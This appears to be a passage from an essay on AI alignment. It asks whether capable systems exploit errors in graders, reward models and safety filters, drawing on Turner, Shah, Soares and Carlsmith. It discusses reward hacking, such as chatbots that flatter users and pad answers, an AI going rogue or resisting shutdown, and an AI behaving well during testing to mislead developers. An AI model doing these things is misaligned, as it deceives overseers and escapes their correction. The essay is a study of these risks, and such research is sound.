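The harm from rare errors depends on how often people use the system and how bad each error is. A failure that occurs once in a million uses would occur about a thousand times a day in a system with a billion daily uses. That is tolerable if the system sorts holiday photographs, but not if a single failure could cause irreversible harm.

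Most of the dispute is about the remaining premise, that a system in ordinary use involves no search for errors.

### An agent with no wish to fool itself

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that whether a capable planner looks for errors depends on its goal. He imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, or about hard work itself.

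At first the boy would study either way, whether he cares about hard work or about his mother's ratings of his plans. But if he cares about the ratings, he will learn her weaknesses as he gets cleverer. She has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that involves the teacher, so he spends more time near the gym. Eventually he might work out that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a particular angle would earn a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. If he cares about hard work, he has no reason to look for such plans.

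Turner uses the term "grader-optimizer" for an agent that aims at the ratings. He was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that could withstand an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident of the same for a grader somewhat smarter than the agent.

Part of the problem is the optimizer's curse, which is that choosing the highest-rated option also favours options with inflated ratings. Suppose that each plan's true value and the error in its rating are independent and normally distributed, both with standard deviation 1. If an agent picks the highest-rated of $n$ plans, the error in the winner's rating averages

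$$\frac{m_n}{\sqrt2},$$

where $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 0.6 for three plans, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.4 for a million. The winner's true value rises by the same amount, so the agent ends up with a good plan that is less good than it expected.

Rare but enormous rating errors become much more dangerous when an agent compares many plans. Suppose that one plan in a million is worthless but gets a higher rating than any good plan. An agent that compares three plans has a 0.0003% chance of choosing a worthless plan this way, while an agent that compares ten million is almost certain to do so. Turner accepts that everyone has a mild form of the optimizer's curse, the tendency to choose options that are overrated. For example, a bad mood might affect which of three research projects someone picks. But he thinks the extreme form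 comes from searching for the highest possible rating.

He describes a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, not as a score to maximize. A person's love of candy might consist of thousands of small habits, and the person would still value candy without one of them, such as salivating at the word "candy". A person's values can also fail badly in some situations without ruining their life. A man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive, can know this and stay away.

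Turner thinks that an agent that can predict the results of its own thinking can avoid dangerous thoughts in the same way. Suppose an agent that values diamonds considers simulating a superintelligence that would try to manipulate it. The agent can predict that the simulation would mislead it into making fewer diamonds, so it works on improving its production methods instead.

This doesn't make the agent immune. Turner agrees that the boy who values hard work might misjudge the risk and let a friend operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. An opponent who controlled what the boy saw could also fool him. People even mislead themselves, as when someone who wants a gold laptop decides that buying it would help the economy.

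The argument also applies only to the finished agent. Turner doesn't object to using a grader to give rewards during training, since an agent rewarded for collecting diamonds may come to value diamonds and not the reward. But ordinary training against reward models has produced chatbots that flatter users and pad their answers. A chatbot can have these habits without trying to fool a grader, because the search for answers that exploit the reward model took place during training.

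### Selecting plans as a kind of search

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that any AI capable enough to be useful must select strongly among plans, however it works inside. If it selects plans for their ratings, it may trick the rater. If it selects them according to values it learned in training, those values may be slightly wrong, and it will pursue them just as hard.

Suppose trainers reward an agent for making diamonds, but once reward it for a picture of diamonds that they mistake for real ones. The agent may come to value pictures of diamonds too. Or it may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and one day fill the universe with quartz. In either case, it would be pursuing what it values rather than fooling itself.

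Turner answered that values can tolerate more imperfection than graders. One person may prefer pink diamonds and another white ones, but Turner expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds. But a grader that badly overrates even one of the plans available to the agent could ruin everything. Shah agreed that values need not be perfect, but said that graders need not be either. They only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit their errors. A grader could also examine the reasoning behind a plan, or even the agent's whole training history, not just the finished plan.

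Shah also doubted that an agent could avoid errors in its own values just by wanting to. A diamond-making agent, for example, might find a cheaper process that leaves some impurities, and would have to decide whether the product is still diamond. If it runs so many factories that a 0.001% saving is worth a great deal, it has a strong incentive to explore the borderline cases of its concept of diamond. Turner answered that such an agent would come across errors while trying to avoid them, whereas a grader-optimizer would seek them out. Shah asked what standard the agent would use to recognize an error.

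This is a serious problem for Turner's case. An agent can predict that a manipulative simulation will mislead it, because it understands what being misled would involve. But if it values quartz, it can't predict in the same way that making quartz would be a mistake. Self-knowledge protects an agent only from errors it can recognize, which leaves out errors that matter to its trainers but not to it.

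Considering only a few plans at a time gives limited protection as well. Shah pointed out that the safety of this approach depends on where the plans come from. In Turner's sketch of a diamond-making agent, the agent draws five possible changes to its current plan from a model, accepts one if it predicts more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Each round is a small search, but repeated rounds amount to a larger one. The word-swap attack by Tamber and colleagues also made a series of small edits, though it compared far more versions at each step and deliberately looked for errors. If small changes to a plan gradually inflate the agent's predictions, the agent could keep accepting them and increase the error without meaning to.

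Another commenter said he faces the same difficulty in his own thinking, because considering more plans makes him more likely both to find an unusually good one and to be fooled by a terrible one. He asked whether someone who compares enough plans is effectively a grader-optimizer. Turner said no, because the person wants a good plan, not a high rating. That difference affects which plans the person generates and how carefully he checks them. But wanting a good plan doesn't help him reject a bad one already on his list if he can't see what is wrong with it.

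### The most face-like image

A dispute about generated faces depended on the same difference between producing plans and scoring them. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) looked for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. Part of that argument is that an AI pursuing its own goals would probably want a future about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. People often support this claim by saying that human values are fragile. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the example of a powerful agent that values experience but has nothing like boredom, so it fills the universe with repetitions of one ideal experience.

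Grace answered this by pointing out that image generators don't leave out the nostrils, even though faces are fragile in the same sense. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was unimpressed. He said he would take notice when the image that a network rated most face-like, out of all possible images, looked human.

Some readers thought his demand was confused. A face generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and setting every number to zero, its most likely value, produces a normal face.

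Soares's defenders replied that an optimizer wouldn't choose that image, but would search for the one that a classifier scores highest, which they expected to look monstrous. The classifier could be the discriminator, a second network that is trained alongside many face generators to tell generated images from real ones. They compared the optimizer to someone who wants an excellent essay rather than the most probable one, which for a language model may be a single word.

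The answer to this was that diffusion models, which turn noise into an image through many small corrections, don't work by maximizing a face score. A user can steer one with a classifier, but the model also keeps the image realistic. In an idealized version, the probability of producing an image $x$ is proportional to

$$p(x)\,c(x)^{\gamma},$$

where $p(x)$ is the image's probability under the unsteered model, $c(x)$ is the classifier's probability that it shows a face, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the steering. This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\log c(x)$ as the score and $1/\gamma$ as the strength of the penalty.

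Suppose the classifier is 90% sure that an ordinary photograph shows a face and 99% sure that a bizarre pattern does. At $\gamma=1$, steering makes the pattern only 1.1 times more likely relative to the photograph, which hardly matters if natural images almost never look like that. At $\gamma=100$ the factor is about 14,000, and at $\gamma=1{,}000$ it is about $10^{41}$. A diffusion model therefore avoids such patterns only while the steering is weak enough for $p(x)$ to dominate. One participant reported a similar effect in planning with diffusion models, where stronger steering gives plans that score higher but are less realistic.

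A critic of the diffusion answer also predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, then steered by a face classifier, would produce few good faces and many nightmarish ones. If he is right, a planner that stays realistic by keeping close to familiar plans will struggle to do anything very new.

Generated faces are good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept without dropping an essential part of it, but much weaker evidence that a network can safely judge the results of a search. A network that scores candidates has to be right about every candidate the search might find, not only about typical cases like those a generator produces.

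The two functions can also interact during training. One commenter predicted that if developers stopped updating the discriminator and kept training the generator, the generator would start making strange images that the discriminator rated highly. Chatbots trained against a fixed reward model have behaved similarly.

### Safety on the inputs that occur

A system might also be safe if it never encounters the situations in which its motives fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar argument in a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs built with current methods will have strange motives and cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith wrote the critique shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic.

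Carlsmith accepts that AIs' motives may be strange, and that pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal hard enough could be disastrous. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to resist shutdown or otherwise go rogue. The motives of such an AI only need to work on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it an opportunity to go rogue. Developers can also reduce the number of these opportunities.

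Carlsmith compares recognizing cats with making the most cat-like image possible. A network with an odd concept of a cat may label most new photographs correctly, even if the image it scores highest looks nothing like a cat. He thinks that refusing to go rogue is more like recognizing cats. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. An AI might have a concept slightly different from honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still rule out the same actions in every case that arises.

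An AI can exploit a filter's errors even if nobody tries to maximize the filter's score. Suppose an AI is trying to make money, a million harmful plans would earn more than the best harmless one, and its filter wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 10,000. About a hundred harmful plans get through, and the AI picks the most profitable. Although it searched only for profit, it ended up with a plan that the filter should have rejected. Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for his approach.

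The same arithmetic shows why he has more hope for moderately capable AIs. If an AI has only ten harmful plans available and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that any of them gets through is about 0.1%, so a filter that would almost certainly fail against a system with a million options may be adequate here.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks developers could avoid some of this by increasing an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then training and testing it at its new level. They would still have to move it from safe inputs to dangerous ones. He concedes that strange motives make its behaviour on the dangerous inputs harder to predict. An AI might also behave well during testing to mislead its developers, which has no parallel in cat recognition.

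Carlsmith uses image classifiers as evidence that networks cope fairly well with unfamiliar inputs, though he says he is no expert on this. The record is mixed, since heavy simulated fog made even an ordinary CIFAR-10 network much less accurate with no attacker involved. He agrees that an AI capable of destroying the world would need to be far more reliable than an image classifier. He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives, and hopes that less capable AIs can help researchers find a better method first.

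### Training without a list of attacks

If something is likely to search for exploits, developers could train a system to withstand the search. But one commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* doubted that anyone could list all of a highly capable AI's possible attacks or label them correctly. The commenter also suspected that adversarial training only treats symptoms, by making a network pay less attention to certain features. In this view, the network would still learn differently from people, for instance by relying too much on fine detail. Another reader answered that this difference shrinks with scale, since one very large vision network relied on shape instead of texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The first commenter wondered whether size was responsible, because researchers had also been changing the training and design of such networks to make them rely more on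 shape.

The list of possible attacks on language models is already open-ended. Researchers usually let an attacker submit any text, and some also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. Training against known attacks can hide the problem, because the errors that remain are the ones developers haven't noticed.

Adversarial training needs both attacks and correct labels, and the labels may be harder to get. People recognize faces almost perfectly, so they can correct a network that gets one wrong. They are much worse at recognizing good plans for the world. If labelers mistake a terrible plan for a wonderful one, adversarial training will make the network give it a high score more reliably.

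The correct labels may also not follow boundaries that a network could learn. One reader suggested that a tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business succeeds, so good and bad plans are mixed together at every scale, as in a fractal. Another replied that profitability is still a definite function of the plan, however complicated, and that the main concern is how easily someone could construct a plan that fools a normally accurate network. But if the boundaries are even partly fractal, the usual method of giving every nearby input the same label would often teach the network wrong labels.

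### How far each argument reaches

The reply works best for a system that produces one typical answer and stops. The essay *imitation learning is probably existentially safe* defends such systems. It argues that a sufficiently advanced learner trained to imitate people would very probably not take control of humanity and let it die out, because no person has ever gained such control and very few would accept human extinction if they did. This argument is reasonable for a good imitator, but it gives less assurance about inputs on which the imitation is poor.

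Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies weakens the protection. Suppose the philosophy student's chatbot writes a bad reply with an undeservedly high score once in 100,000 attempts. If she shows users its first reply, they will almost never see one of these. If she has it write a thousand replies and shows the one with the highest score, users will see one about 1% of the time. Turner's argument doesn't help here, because the student's program selects the reply and the chatbot's motives play no part.

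| Kind of system | Where a search could come from | Argument for safety | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples one typical answer | Earlier training against a proxy | Errors stay as rare as they are in its normal output | Heavy use and unfamiliar inputs |
| Picks the best of many drafts | The selection itself | Few drafts give little selection | Errors in the score become more common as drafts are added |
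| Plans towards a goal | The planning | Turner's self-aware agent and Carlsmith's filter | Wrong values, and harmful plans that pass the filter |
| Faces opponents | The opponents | Few dangerous options, as Carlsmith proposes | Opponents choose the inputs it meets |

Many systems belong in more than one row. A model that drafts an answer, checks it and revises it is both sampling and selecting, and it is also planning if it works out steps towards a goal.

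A system's harmless objective protects it least when it has opponents, because they can search for its errors themselves. KataGo's search was designed to find winning moves, not positions in which it misjudged a ring of stones, but an attacker led it into such positions. Similarly, a public chatbot may sample only one reply to each prompt, but its users can reword their requests as often as they like and share whatever works, so together they search for exploits even if the chatbot does not.
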